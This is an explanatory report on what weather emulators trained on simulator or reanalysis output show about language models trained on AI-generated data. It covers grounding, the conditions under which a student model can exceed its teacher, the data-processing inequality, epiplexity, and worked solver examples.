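# Weather emulators trained on simulator output, and what they show about AI trained on AI-generated data

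## How weather emulators and AI models come to learn from other models

A weather emulator is a neural network that forecasts the weather after learning from many examples of how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. Most of those examples come from simulators, which are computer programs that calculate the weather from the equations of physics, or from simulator output that meteorologists have corrected with observations. Few come straight from thermometers and satellites. Even so, several groups had built emulators that beat the best physics-based forecasting system on key measures by 2023, according to *ACE*, a paper on an emulator for climate studies (Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues, 2023).

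Similarly, AI developers increasingly train language models on text, code and worked solutions that other models wrote. This is synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model or simulator rather than recorded by instruments or written by people. Some predictions about AI depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which is in turn better at building the next one. How good a model can become by training on synthetic data matters for those predictions.

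Weather emulators are a useful case to study first because their accuracy is easier to measure: instruments record what the atmosphere did. A language model's accuracy is harder to measure when there are no agreed correct answers. Below, "teacher" means the system that produced the training data, and "student" means the model trained on it.

### What a simulator calculates and where it goes wrong

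A simulator divides the atmosphere into layers of boxes on a grid that covers the globe. Each box holds a few numbers, such as temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. The program uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how fast each number is changing, then updates the numbers to their values one time step later, usually a matter of minutes. It repeats this many times to produce a ten-day forecast. Nobody can solve the equations exactly, so the program solves an approximate version of them.

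Part of the error comes from the size of the boxes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs its forecasts with 9 km between grid points and 137 vertical levels, compared with 208 km and 19 levels in an early version. Even a 9 km box has only one temperature for about 80 square kilometres of hillside, town and lake. The time step adds more error, because the program applies the same rates of change for several minutes while the real rates shift. Smaller boxes and shorter steps help, but halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of boxes in each layer and usually requires shorter steps too. Modellers also simplify the equations. ECMWF's routine forecasts still assume that the pressure at any height exactly balances the weight of the air above it, which is nearly true of large weather systems but less true inside a thunderstorm.

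Clouds are harder to simulate. An ordinary cumulus cloud is less than a kilometre across, so it fits inside a single box and the equations never act on it directly. Modellers handle such small processes through parametrization, which means writing formulas that estimate their combined effect from the average conditions in the box. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* lists radiation, convection (the rising of warm, moist air), clouds, turbulence and the drag of small hills among the processes that need this treatment. The formula for deep convection is based on the assumption that storms use up the energy stored in an unstable column of air over a given length of time, and it sets the strength of the updraught to match. The radiation formula takes so much computation that some configurations run it in full only once an hour, on a coarser grid. These approximate formulas produce the rainfall and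 near-surface temperature in a forecast, which are what most people want from it.

Errors in these formulas can be large, and they tend to repeat. If a convection formula sets off storms too early in the day, it will do so whenever conditions favor storms. ECMWF credits a revision of its convection formulas between 2006 and 2008 with a breakthrough in predictive skill, most visibly for a slow pattern of tropical rainfall called the Madden-Julian Oscillation. ECMWF also reports in its history of the model that, at measuring sites on land, fairly simple statistical models still estimate the flow of heat and moisture from the ground better than physics-based schemes do, especially in extreme conditions.

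### How an emulator learns

An emulator replaces the equations with a neural network trained to reproduce the step-by-step behaviour of a simulator or a recorded system. ACE, built by Watt-Meyer and colleagues, is a clear example because its training data came from a simulator that ran with no observations to correct it.

The team ran FV3GFS, the atmospheric part of the United States weather model, eleven times for ten years each, and saved the state of the simulated atmosphere every six hours. They kept one run aside for checking. At four states a day, the other ten give about 146,000 pairs of successive states. In training, the network receives the earlier state of a pair, together with outside conditions such as sunlight and sea surface temperature, and outputs a guess at the later one:

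state six hours later ≈ f(state now, outside conditions)

Here f is the network, which has about 200 million adjustable numbers, or weights. A loss function measures the gap between the network's prediction and the state that FV3GFS produced. Training adjusts the weights to shrink that gap, without giving the network the equations.

To forecast further than six hours ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the network's latest output back in as its next input, without changing the network. This is called a rollout. ACE stayed stable in a rollout of 100 simulated years, again about 146,000 steps, although a few quantities, such as global rainfall, varied too much from year to year. ACE needs about one second on a single graphics processor to simulate a day, while FV3GFS took about 77 seconds on 96 processor cores.

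Emulators that predict six hours ahead equally well can differ in how accurately they reproduce the long-term climate. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained five copies of ACE that differed only in their random starting weights. All five did about equally well on the six-hour task and stayed stable for ten years, but the errors in their average climate differed by up to a factor of four, depending on the variable. The team reported results for the best copy, so ACE's published scores are somewhat better than an average training run would give.

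A rollout is different from a generation, which is a round of training a new model on data that includes its predecessor's output. During a rollout, the weights stay fixed and errors build up in the simulated weather, so they disappear when someone starts a new run from a good initial state. Over generations, errors can enter the next model's weights and stay there. ACE ran for 146,000 steps without being trained on its own output, so its stability is evidence about rollouts but doesn't show what would happen over generations.

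### How observations correct a forecast

A simulator needs a starting state for every box, and instruments alone cannot supply one. Weather stations cluster on land, satellites mostly measure radiation from which scientists have to infer temperature and humidity, and every reading has some error. Small errors in the starting state grow as the forecast runs, and after about two weeks little useful detail is left. Weather services therefore correct their simulators continually through data assimilation. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject describes this as combining the latest observations with a short forecast to get the best possible estimate of the current state, which meteorologists call the analysis.

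The Met Office, Britain's weather service, repeats the process every six hours for its global model. The cycle runs roughly like this:

1. The simulator makes a short forecast from the previous analysis. This is the background, a first estimate of the atmosphere now.
2. A set of equations converts the background into the quantities that instruments measure, so that like meets like.
3. The system compares the two, using tens of millions of observations, and shifts the background towards them. The size of the shift depends on how large the errors on each side are likely to be.
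4. The corrected state becomes the analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

A worked example from Liu (2025), in *Basics of Data Assimilation*, a lecture from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reduces this to one number, the morning temperature in St Andrews in Scotland. Suppose the forecast is 10 degrees with a typical error of 1.5, and the thermometer reads 15 degrees with a typical error of 1. The thermometer is more reliable, so it should count for more. Its weight comes from the squared errors:

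weight of the observation = 1.5² / (1.5² + 1²) = 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.692

analysis = 10 + 0.692 × (15 − 10) ≈ 13.46 degrees

The combined estimate has a typical error of 0.83 degrees, smaller than that of the forecast or the thermometer alone. A poor second estimate still adds information if it gets a suitably small weight.

The same method can correct the forecast for places that have no instruments. Liu adds Edinburgh to the example and supposes that nobody takes a reading there. Forecast errors in two nearby towns tend to go together, so a forecast that was too cold in St Andrews was probably too cold in Edinburgh. If the typical forecast error is 1.5 degrees in both towns and the correlation between the errors is 0.8, the St Andrews reading raises the Edinburgh estimate by about 2.8 degrees. Real systems do this for millions of values at once. Much of an analysis therefore consists of values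 for places where no instrument took a reading, and their accuracy depends on how well the system's designers have estimated the pattern of errors.

The calculation also assumes that neither source is biased. If the forecast in the example is always one degree too cold, the analysis will be about 0.3 degrees too cold, because the forecast carries 31 per cent of the weight. Observations reduce this bias but do not remove it, and they reduce it least where there are few instruments.

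Weather services keep changing their models, which makes their old analyses less suitable as training data. A training lecture from ECMWF (2026) puts the number of updates at one or two a year, and each can leave a jump in the archive that has nothing to do with the weather. A reanalysis avoids these jumps by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of old observations to reconstruct past weather. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes the result as "maps without gaps". The most important reanalysis for machine learning is ERA5, which covers January 1940 to the present. According to DKRZ's *ECMWF Reanalysis Products*, a guide from the German Climate Computing Centre, ERA5 has a value for every hour on 137 levels, at a spacing of about 31 km. It supplies the training data for most of the leading machine learning forecast systems, according to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens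 new opportunities for global reanalysis*.

### Ranking the training sets

These sources differ in how much observation they contain. Free-running simulation has the least, because no measurements correct the simulated atmosphere once the run begins. Some observation still enters indirectly. ACE's training runs used sea surface temperatures averaged over 1982 to 2012, and modellers adjust their formulas to fit observations of the real atmosphere. Reanalysis comes next, with a great deal of observation over Europe in 2020 and much less over the Southern Ocean in 1945. Raw observations rank highest, though they have gaps and instrument faults. ECMWF's experimental model AIFS-DOP learns from them directly.

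Where a learned model's output falls in this order depends on the model's training data. ACE's output contains no more observational information than the FV3GFS runs it was trained on, while the output of an emulator trained on ERA5 indirectly contains some of what instruments recorded over eighty years. So when a learned model is used to train other models, as the atmosphere-and-ocean model DLESyM has been, its own training data determine how much those models can learn from it about the real world.

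Watt-Meyer and colleagues deliberately trained ACE on pure simulation. The observational record is short and covers only the recent past, so a network trained on it may fail in a warmer climate. A simulator can produce as many years as the computing budget allows, in any climate the researchers choose. A reanalysis also contains small jumps where observations shifted the forecast, and these don't correspond to any physical process. The drawback of pure simulation is that ACE also learned the errors of its simulator, FV3GFS. Watt-Meyer and colleagues scored ACE mainly against FV3GFS, so their results would not show errors that both share. They suggest further training on reanalysis as one possible remedy.

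### The same choices in AI

For a language model, the nearest thing to raw observation is text that people wrote. The match is loose, because a web page records what someone chose to write and may be wrong, and models now help choose which human-written pages are used for training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes how the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate documents for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings to pick which pages to keep. Models trained on the selected pages scored 12 per cent higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than models trained on unfiltered text.

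That classifier is also a small case of distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Developers use distillation on a larger scale to pass a big model's abilities on to models that cost less to run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models, built on the open Qwen and Llama families, that it had trained on solutions from the R1 project. These smaller models learned from R1 in roughly the way ACE learned from FV3GFS.

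Developers can also train a model on its own output after discarding part of it. To make R1, DeepSeek had an intermediate version write many solutions to each problem, kept the ones that reached the correct answer, and used those in training the final model. This check is an example of a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects a model's outputs by a test, such as running a program or checking a proof. A verifier adds information that the model's own text did not contain, much as a thermometer reading does in data assimilation. But assimilation moves a wrong value towards the right one by a calculated amount, while a verifier can only keep or drop a solution.

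Repeating the process gives several generations. In 2024, Meta refined its Llama 3 models in six rounds after the main training. Each round used synthetic data from its latest models and new human judgements. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a more ambitious version, self-improvement, which it defines as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the results of the last. The definition still allows help from teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators. It therefore covers both systems that test every answer against the world and systems that test none, even though this is the difference that matters most here.

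### What the comparison is for

In the rest of this report, "grounding" means correction from any source other than the model's own output. Using one term for both fields makes them easier to compare.

| | Weather | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A simulator, or the assimilation system behind a reanalysis | The model that wrote or rated the training data |
| Student | The emulator | The model trained on that data |
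| Grounding | Observations from instruments | Human-written text, experiments, program tests, proof checkers |
| Little grounding | Free-running simulation | Unchecked model output |
| Partial grounding | Reanalysis | Model output that a verifier has filtered, or that developers have mixed with human text |
| One more generation | A new emulator trained on an emulator's output | A new model trained on its predecessor's output |

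The two kinds of teacher get their knowledge from different sources, which the table doesn't show. People wrote the simulator's equations from physics, so a simulator contains knowledge that didn't come from a training set. A teacher language model got most of its knowledge from human text, and its students may already have been trained on much of the same text.

If we keep that difference in mind, the comparison can help with three questions. The first is whether a student can become more accurate than the teacher that generated its training data, and how. The second is how much grounding this takes, and whether a small amount in the right places can be as effective as a large amount. The third is why some chains of models trained on model output end in model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety over the generations, while others hold steady or improve.

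## What it means to exceed a teacher, and the argument that no student can

A student exceeds its teacher if it makes smaller errors than the teacher, measured against a reference that neither of them produced. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, turn this into a formula. They study simulators of simple physical systems, such as a substance drifting in a steady current, for which a more accurate calculation is available as the reference. Their superiority ratio divides the student's error by the teacher's:

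ξ(t) = E[ d( fᵗ(u), Rᵗ(u) ) ] / E[ d( Pᵗ(u), Rᵗ(u) ) ]

Here u is a starting state, f is the student, P is the teacher and R is the reference. The superscript t means applying a system t times, so fᵗ(u) is the student's rollout after t steps. The function d measures the error between two states, and E averages over many starting states. The student exceeds the teacher when the ratio is below 1. For example, if the student is off by 1.5 degrees on average and the teacher by 2, the ratio is 0.75.

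Koehler and Thuerey report ratios below 1 for several simple systems and several kinds of network. This contradicts what they call the conventional wisdom about emulators, that a network trained on the output of an inaccurate simulator should at best be as accurate as that simulator.

### What the ratio depends on

The formula doesn't specify the reference, the starting states, the error measure or the number of steps. Changing any one of them can affect whether the ratio is above or below 1.

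Koehler and Thuerey use a reference that solves the same equations as the teacher with smaller numerical errors, so their ratio measures how well each system solves the equations, not whether the equations are right. For a weather emulator, the reference has to come from observations, usually through an analysis, which has its own errors. Where instruments are sparse, the analysis stays close to the simulator forecast used to produce it. If that simulator is also the teacher, the teacher will look more accurate there than it is.

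The starting states matter because a student may handle unfamiliar conditions better or worse than familiar ones. If the test states resemble the training states, the student should not beat the teacher on the first step, because it was trained to copy the teacher on that step. It can still beat the teacher later if its errors build up more slowly. Koehler and Thuerey call this autoregressive superiority, where the ratio is at least 1 after one step but later falls below 1. When a student does better than the teacher on states unlike those in its training data, they call it state-space superiority, which can appear on the first step.

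Depending on the error measure, a student with no forecasting skill can still have a low error ratio. Suppose a simulator forecasts the temperature so far ahead that its forecast is unrelated to the real temperature, but the simulated temperatures still vary as much as real ones. If the real temperature has variance σ², the simulator's mean squared error is 2σ², because the forecast and the real temperature each contribute σ². A student that always predicts the long-run average has a mean squared error of σ², half the simulator's, so its ratio is 0.5. Watt-Meyer and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which an earlier emulator trained to predict 14 or 30 days ahead produced smooth forecasts close to the long-run average.

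With this much freedom, a determined researcher can probably find a combination of choices that gives a ratio below 1. Koehler and Thuerey suggest running such a search deliberately, to learn when the effect occurs, and they don't expect any student to win under all conditions. A single ratio below 1 is more convincing when the researchers fixed the four choices before looking at the results.

### Many teachers and a reward

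The superiority ratio assumes one teacher and a reference that gives the right answer. Language models learn from many people, and often nobody has the right answer to hand. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, propose a definition for that case, which they test on chess. In their setup there are k experts. For each situation x, an expert picked at random supplies an answer y, and a reward function r(x, y) rates the answer. R is the average reward that an expert or a model earns over a set of test situations. Transcendence means that

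R(student) > the largest of R(expert 1), …, R(expert k)

To transcend the experts that taught it, a student has to beat the best one. If three experts average 60, 70 and 80 points, a student that averages 75 beats two of them but has not transcended the group.

A student can beat the best individual expert and still do much worse than the experts could together. Suppose a test has equal numbers of openings and endgames. One expert scores 100 on openings and 0 on endgames, and another does the reverse, so both average 50. A student that scores 60 on everything transcends them, but anyone who asked the right expert each time would score 100.

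Zhang and colleagues also prove that pure imitation never achieves transcendence in this setup. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, training produces a student that gives each answer exactly as often as the experts together gave it. Its average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. In the example with three experts, that average is 70. To exceed the best expert, the student has to depart from imitation, for instance by choosing its most probable answer more often than the experts did.

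The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may be possible without this assumption. If people mostly answer questions in their own field, the training data contain more good answers than any one person could give, and a model that only imitates the data would benefit.

### Scoring a student against its own teacher

If the teacher is also the reference, the teacher's error is zero by definition. The student's error cannot be less than zero, so the student can at best match the teacher. The denominator of the superiority ratio is also zero, so the ratio is undefined.

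ACE is in this position because Watt-Meyer and colleagues scored it mainly against FV3GFS, the free-running simulator whose output it was trained on. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even two runs of FV3GFS give slightly different ten-year averages. The team therefore compared FV3GFS runs with one another to see how a perfect emulator would score, and treated the result as the upper limit on skill. ACE can approach that limit, but no score on this scale would show that it is better than FV3GFS.

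The team also compared ACE with a coarser version of FV3GFS, which had 200 km between grid points instead of 100 km and a time step twice as long. ACE came closer to the 100 km model's ten-year averages on 41 of 44 output variables, and its error for rainfall was about 42 per cent smaller. This is good evidence that ACE copies its teacher well, but it doesn't show which of the three systems is closest to the real climate.

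A student that corrected one of its teacher's errors would lose points on such a test. Suppose the real average rainfall somewhere is 3.0 mm a day, FV3GFS gives 3.3 and an emulator gives 3.1. The emulator's error is 0.2 when scored against FV3GFS, but only 0.1 when scored against real rainfall, which is one third of the teacher's error of 0.3. Koehler and Thuerey warn that a benchmark built from a flawed simulator can penalise the more physically accurate emulator.

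The same caution applies to ACE's test with historical sea surface temperatures. Watt-Meyer and colleagues gave ACE the temperatures recorded from 1990 to 2020, which included warmer water than any in its training data. The emulator remained stable, with a typical error of 0.5 degrees in average near-surface air temperature. But this error was again measured against the simulator, FV3GFS, run with the same sea temperatures, and not against thermometer readings.

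When an emulator trained on the ERA5 reanalysis beats a simulator, that simulator is usually not its teacher. Its teacher is the assimilation system behind ERA5, which had observations from the time it describes, while the simulator is a physics-based forecast that has to predict that time from earlier data. An emulator can beat the forecast and still be less accurate than the reanalysis it learned from, so a headline that it "beats the simulator" may be true even if it has not exceeded its teacher in the sense used here.

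### More accurate, or only cheaper

ACE's clearest advantage over FV3GFS is that it runs faster and uses about a hundredth of the energy. The usual way to save computing time is to run a coarser version of FV3GFS, but that version still needs about 45 seconds on 24 processor cores for each simulated day, while ACE needs about one second on one graphics processor. For a fixed computing budget, ACE therefore reproduces the 100 km model more faithfully than the coarser version does.

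ACE saves computing only for someone who plans to run it a great deal, because it takes a lot of computing to create. Each copy took 63 hours to train on four graphics processors, and the training data had to be generated first. At FV3GFS's speed, the eleven ten-year runs would take about 36 days one after another.

Needing less compute per run can improve accuracy somewhat, because a researcher can average a hundred runs instead of relying on one. Averaging cancels much of the chance variation between runs, but if every run is too wet over the Amazon, the average will be too wet as well. Like ACE, distilled language models are often valuable because they take little compute to run, and this is true whether or not they exceed their teachers.

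### The impossibility argument

The conventional wisdom has an argument behind it, which becomes easier to judge when broken into steps:

1. The student sees only the teacher's output.
2. The training loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly.
3. An exact copy has all of the teacher's errors.
4. Any departure from the exact copy adds further error.

It follows that the student's error is at least as large as the teacher's, and the superiority ratio is never below 1.

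Step 3 is true by definition. Step 1 is true of the training data, but not of everything that shapes the student. For example, ACE's network design respects the symmetries of a sphere. Its designers chose it because they know the shape of the Earth, so the network didn't have to learn that from simulations.

Step 2 is true, but training doesn't produce an exact copy. The loss compares student and teacher only one step ahead, on a limited set of states. That is why the five copies of ACE could have nearly the same loss but such different errors in their long-run climate. Those errors were distances from FV3GFS, so they are not evidence that any copy exceeded it. They do show that students can match a teacher about equally well in training and then depart from it in different ways.

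The argument therefore depends on step 4, which is the weak step. Suppose the true temperature is 10 degrees and the teacher outputs 12. One student outputs 11.5 and another 12.5. Both are half a degree from the teacher, so a loss that measures distance from the teacher gives them the same score. But the first student has an error of 1.5 and a ratio of 0.75, while the second has an error of 2.5 and a ratio of 1.25. Any output between 8 and 12 degrees would be more accurate than the teacher's.

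For a whole map of temperatures, the same point can be written with vectors. Let s be the student's output, p the teacher's and r the reference. Then

|s − r|² = |p − r|² + |s − p|² − 2 (s − p) · (r − p)

The left side is the student's squared error. The right side has the teacher's squared error, the squared size of the student's departure from the teacher, and a term that depends on the direction of that departure. The quantity r − p is the correction the teacher needs. The last term reduces the student's error if the departure points the same way as this correction, and increases it if the departure points the opposite way.

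The formula also shows why step 4 sounds reasonable. When a student's departures are unrelated to the teacher's errors, the last term averages out to zero and the departures only add error. With a typical teacher error of 2 degrees and unrelated departures of 0.5 degrees, the student's typical error is √(4 + 0.25) ≈ 2.06 degrees, or 1.03 times the teacher's. Random copying errors therefore make a student slightly worse, as the conventional wisdom predicts. For a student to exceed its teacher, something must make its departures tend to correct the teacher's errors.

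### What the data-processing inequality forbids

A more formal version of the argument comes from information theory. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that carry information about it, and Y anything computed from X without further access to W. The data-processing inequality states that

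I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing data can lose information about the world but cannot add any. An emulator trained on a simulator's output therefore cannot contain more information about the real atmosphere than that output did, apart from whatever its designers built in.

This means that a student cannot learn some things at all. Watt-Meyer and colleagues merged the 63 vertical layers of FV3GFS into 8 before training ACE, and no method of training on those 8 layers can recover detail that they don't determine. A free-running simulation also contains almost no information about the weather on a particular real day, so a student trained on it alone cannot determine whether it rained in Paris on 3 March 2011.

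The inequality does not rule out a lower error, because information and accuracy are different quantities. A clock that is always five minutes fast is never right, but it carries as much information as a perfect clock because its reading determines the exact time. Subtracting five minutes removes the whole error without adding any information.

Something must still make the learner subtract five minutes, and a constraint on its answers can do that. Suppose a station clerk uses the fast clock to record departures at 9:05, 10:05 and 11:05. A learner is trained on these records alone, but it can only produce timetables in which trains leave on the hour or the half hour. The closest fit is 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. Each time differs from the training data by five minutes, but if the trains leave on the hour, the learner's timetable is exactly right and its superiority ratio is zero.

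The constraint in this example is an inductive bias, a preference for some kinds of solution that comes from a model's design and training method rather than from the data. It helps only if it matches reality. If the clock ran 20 minutes fast, the records would read 9:20, 10:20 and 11:20, and the same learner would settle on the half hour. Its error would be 30 minutes against the clerk's 20, a ratio of 1.5. If the clock was right and the trains left at five past, the learner would introduce errors into correct records. The records alone cannot show which case holds, so someone would have to know something about railways or check a second clock.

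### Learners with limited computing power

The data-processing inequality covers all the information that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that for real learners, whose computing power is limited, a calculation can create something new to learn even when it adds no information in the usual sense.

One example from Finzi and colleagues is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is short, so by standard measures the finished program contains almost no information beyond the rules and the procedure. Yet its networks have tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and it plays better than any human. The researchers think a useful theory should count what it learned as information.

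Their measure is called epiplexity. It starts from the idea that a good model is a way to compress data. To describe a dataset X, one can write a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, then spend extra bits on whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one with the shortest total description:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

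The first term, |P|, is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is available. For the best program P*, these two parts have names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

Epiplexity is therefore the amount of structure worth storing for a learner with this budget, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that remains unpredictable to it. A sequence of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while endless repetition of 01 has little of either. In a comparison of text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

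Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss at each training step lies above the final loss. A large total means the network kept learning structure for a long time. The more rigorous method typically gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

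Their experiment on creating structure by calculation uses a row of 64 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to pick one. The team ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first, estimating epiplexity for 100 million tokens of final rows. They compared three rules:

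- Rule 15 produces regular patterns. The models learned to predict them quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The loss did not improve with training, so entropy was high and epiplexity low.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the team spent more computing power, and epiplexity was by far the highest.

The three programs are equally short and cost the same to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

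In another experiment, the models learned to reason backwards from a result, although the program that generated their data only runs forwards. The team ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the lowest value possible. To reach it, the model had to work out from the visible part of the final row which hidden values were still possible. Five hidden cells have 32 possible combinations, and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially with the number of cells hidden. Epiplexity also rose.

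### Whether information is still conserved

A defender of the data-processing inequality can accept all these results. The blogger lydianottingham describes a challenge to the inequality that involves encrypted text, and thinks that challenges of this kind miss the point. Someone with enough computing power can decrypt the text, and a learner will then find it more useful for predicting labels. But the encrypted text already determined everything in the decrypted text, so decryption made the information usable without adding to it.

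An experiment by Finzi and colleagues supports this reading. They trained models on rule 54 with increasing amounts of computing power. At first epiplexity rose, as the models picked up more regularities in the moving patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that wrote out the row every four steps until the end did better. Epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short rule itself. The smaller models had relied on the regularities as shortcuts because they didn't have enough computing power to do the full calculation.

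A second problem, which Finzi and colleagues stress, is that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whatever that structure is about, so higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. In their chess test, models trained on the higher-epiplexity version of the data were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving puzzles. Epiplexity could be an even poorer guide to a weather emulator's accuracy. If a simulator's convection formula sets off storms too early, the mistimed storms also form regular patterns, and an emulator that learns them absorbs more structure without getting any closer to the real atmosphere.

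How much the inequality matters in practice therefore depends on where the teacher's errors come from. In chess, the rules determine which moves win, so a player who knows them lacks only computing power, and self-play can make up for that. Much of mathematics is similar. Some of a simulator's errors come from solving known equations with large grid boxes and long time steps, and a student with a suitable inductive bias might reduce these using the simulator's output alone. Other errors are about the world, such as a wrong value for how readily clouds turn into rain. Correcting that value requires measurements of real rain, unless the student's design happens to favour the right one.

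## How a student can correct a teacher's systematic errors

Koehler and Thuerey trained their networks only on the output of deliberately crude solvers, which are programs that calculate approximate solutions to an equation. The training data contained no observations and no output from better simulations, so when a network was more accurate than its solver, the improvement had to come from inductive bias.

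One of their students has only two adjustable numbers, so a reader can follow the whole process by hand.

### A solver that flattens waves

The example uses the advection equation, which describes a substance carried along by a steady current. In the exact solution, the concentration pattern moves downstream without changing shape. Koehler and Thuerey place the substance on a closed loop divided into equal cells. The CFL number (named after Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy), which is the number of cells the current crosses in one time step, is 3.

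An explicit solver calculates each new value directly from old values nearby. The simplest one becomes unstable when the CFL number is above 1. The teacher in this example is an implicit solver, which finds all the new values together and stays stable with longer steps. At a CFL number of 3, it requires in every cell that

4 × (new value here) − 3 × (new value one cell upstream) = old value here

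The drawback is that this solver smears the pattern out as it moves.

The smearing is easiest to measure one wave at a time. Any pattern on the loop is a sum of waves, and the solver acts on each of them separately. Let f be the frequency in waves per cell, so that f = 1/12 means a wave 12 cells long. One time step multiplies the wave by a complex number. The size of that number gives the change in the wave's height, and its angle gives the distance the wave moves:

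true solution: e^(−i6πf)

solver: 1 / (4 − 3e^(−i2πf))

The true multiplier has size 1 for every wave because the pattern keeps its shape. The solver's multiplier is smaller than 1 and shrinks as the waves get shorter. In one step, a wave 24 cells long keeps 74 per cent of its height, and a wave 6 cells long keeps 28 per cent. This error is systematic because it is the same at every step.

### A student with two numbers

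The student calculates each new value from two old ones:

new value here = θ0 × (old value here) + θ1 × (old value one cell upstream)

This multiplies a wave of frequency f by θ0 + θ1e^(−i2πf). It has the same form as the simplest explicit solver, except that θ0 and θ1 are learned in training.

Koehler and Thuerey train this student on waves of one length only. With two free numbers, it can match both the size and the angle of the teacher's multiplier at that length. Suppose the training waves are 12 cells long. The teacher's multiplier is then about 0.333 − 0.356i, and the student matches it when

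θ1 ≈ 0.356 / sin 30° ≈ 0.712

θ0 ≈ 0.333 − 0.712 × cos 30° ≈ −0.284

We calculated all the figures in this example from the paper's formulas. The paper's appendix swaps the labels on the solutions for θ0 and θ1. The table compares teacher and student on four wavelengths after one step, and a ratio below 1 means the student did better.

| Wavelength | Height kept by teacher | Height kept by student | Ratio of height errors | Ratio of total errors |
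|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 cells (f = 1/24) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 12 cells (f = 1/12, training) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 cells (f = 1/8) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 6 cells (f = 1/6) | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.02 |

The student preserves the height of short waves much better than its teacher does, and the height of long waves much worse. The reason is in the size of its multiplier:

√(θ0² + θ1² + 2θ0θ1 cos 2πf)

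Because θ0 is negative and θ1 is positive, the last term reduces the size of the student's multiplier most for long waves. The size rises steadily as the waves get shorter, from 0.43 for a flat state to 0.995 for waves two cells long, the shortest the grid can hold. Over the same range, the teacher's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.14. The two curves cross at 12 cells, where training made them agree. Since the correct size is always 1, the student is better than the teacher on waves shorter than 12 cells and worse on longer ones.

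Because the student has only two numbers, it cannot copy the teacher's tendency to flatten short waves more than long ones. The same limitation causes its failures. When the concentration is uniform, the teacher correctly leaves it unchanged, but the student removes 57 per cent of the substance in one step.

The last column of the table includes errors in position as well as height, and it is less favourable to the student. A wave 6 cells long should move three cells in a step. The student moves it about 1.4 cells and the teacher about 0.8, and the student's wave height is also more accurate. But the student's total error is slightly larger, because a tall wave in the wrong place causes larger errors than a low one. At 8 cells, the student's total error is smaller than the teacher's. Koehler and Thuerey score height and position separately in this part of their work, and the student does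 better on both measures.

The advantage also fades during a rollout. On the 6-cell wave, the ratio of height errors rises from 0.53 after one step to 0.91 after five and 0.99 after ten. By then, both systems have flattened the wave almost completely. Koehler and Thuerey found the same pattern in their own calculations, where the advantage disappeared sooner at higher CFL numbers.

### Why the errors shrink

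Two other equations help to separate the possible reasons for a gain. One is the diffusion equation, which describes how heat or a dissolved substance spreads. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026, the same researcher as Koehler) works through this case in detail. PDEs are partial differential equations, which physics simulators usually solve. The teacher is an implicit solver that smooths short waves too little. The student has the form of an explicit solver, which smooths them too much, with one free number in place of the strength of diffusion.

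In his example the true diffusion strength is 0.5, and a student trained on waves about 7 cells long learns a value of about 0.41. For waves 4 cells long, the correct multiplier is 0.54, the teacher's is 0.67 and the student's is 0.59, so the student's error is roughly a third of the teacher's (again our own arithmetic). The student has learned the wrong strength, but its form errs in the opposite direction from the teacher's, so the two errors partly cancel.

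For the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges, the student benefits from training on waves where its teacher is already right. The teacher starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly, but stops before it has finished, which leaves large errors in the long waves. The student has the form of the finished solution and learns only an overall factor. By the formulas in the paper, the teacher's answer for waves 4 cells long is complete after a single iteration, so a student trained on those waves learns a factor of exactly 1. It then gives the finished answer for long waves too, although its teacher never supplied one, and the only remaining error comes from the size of the cells.

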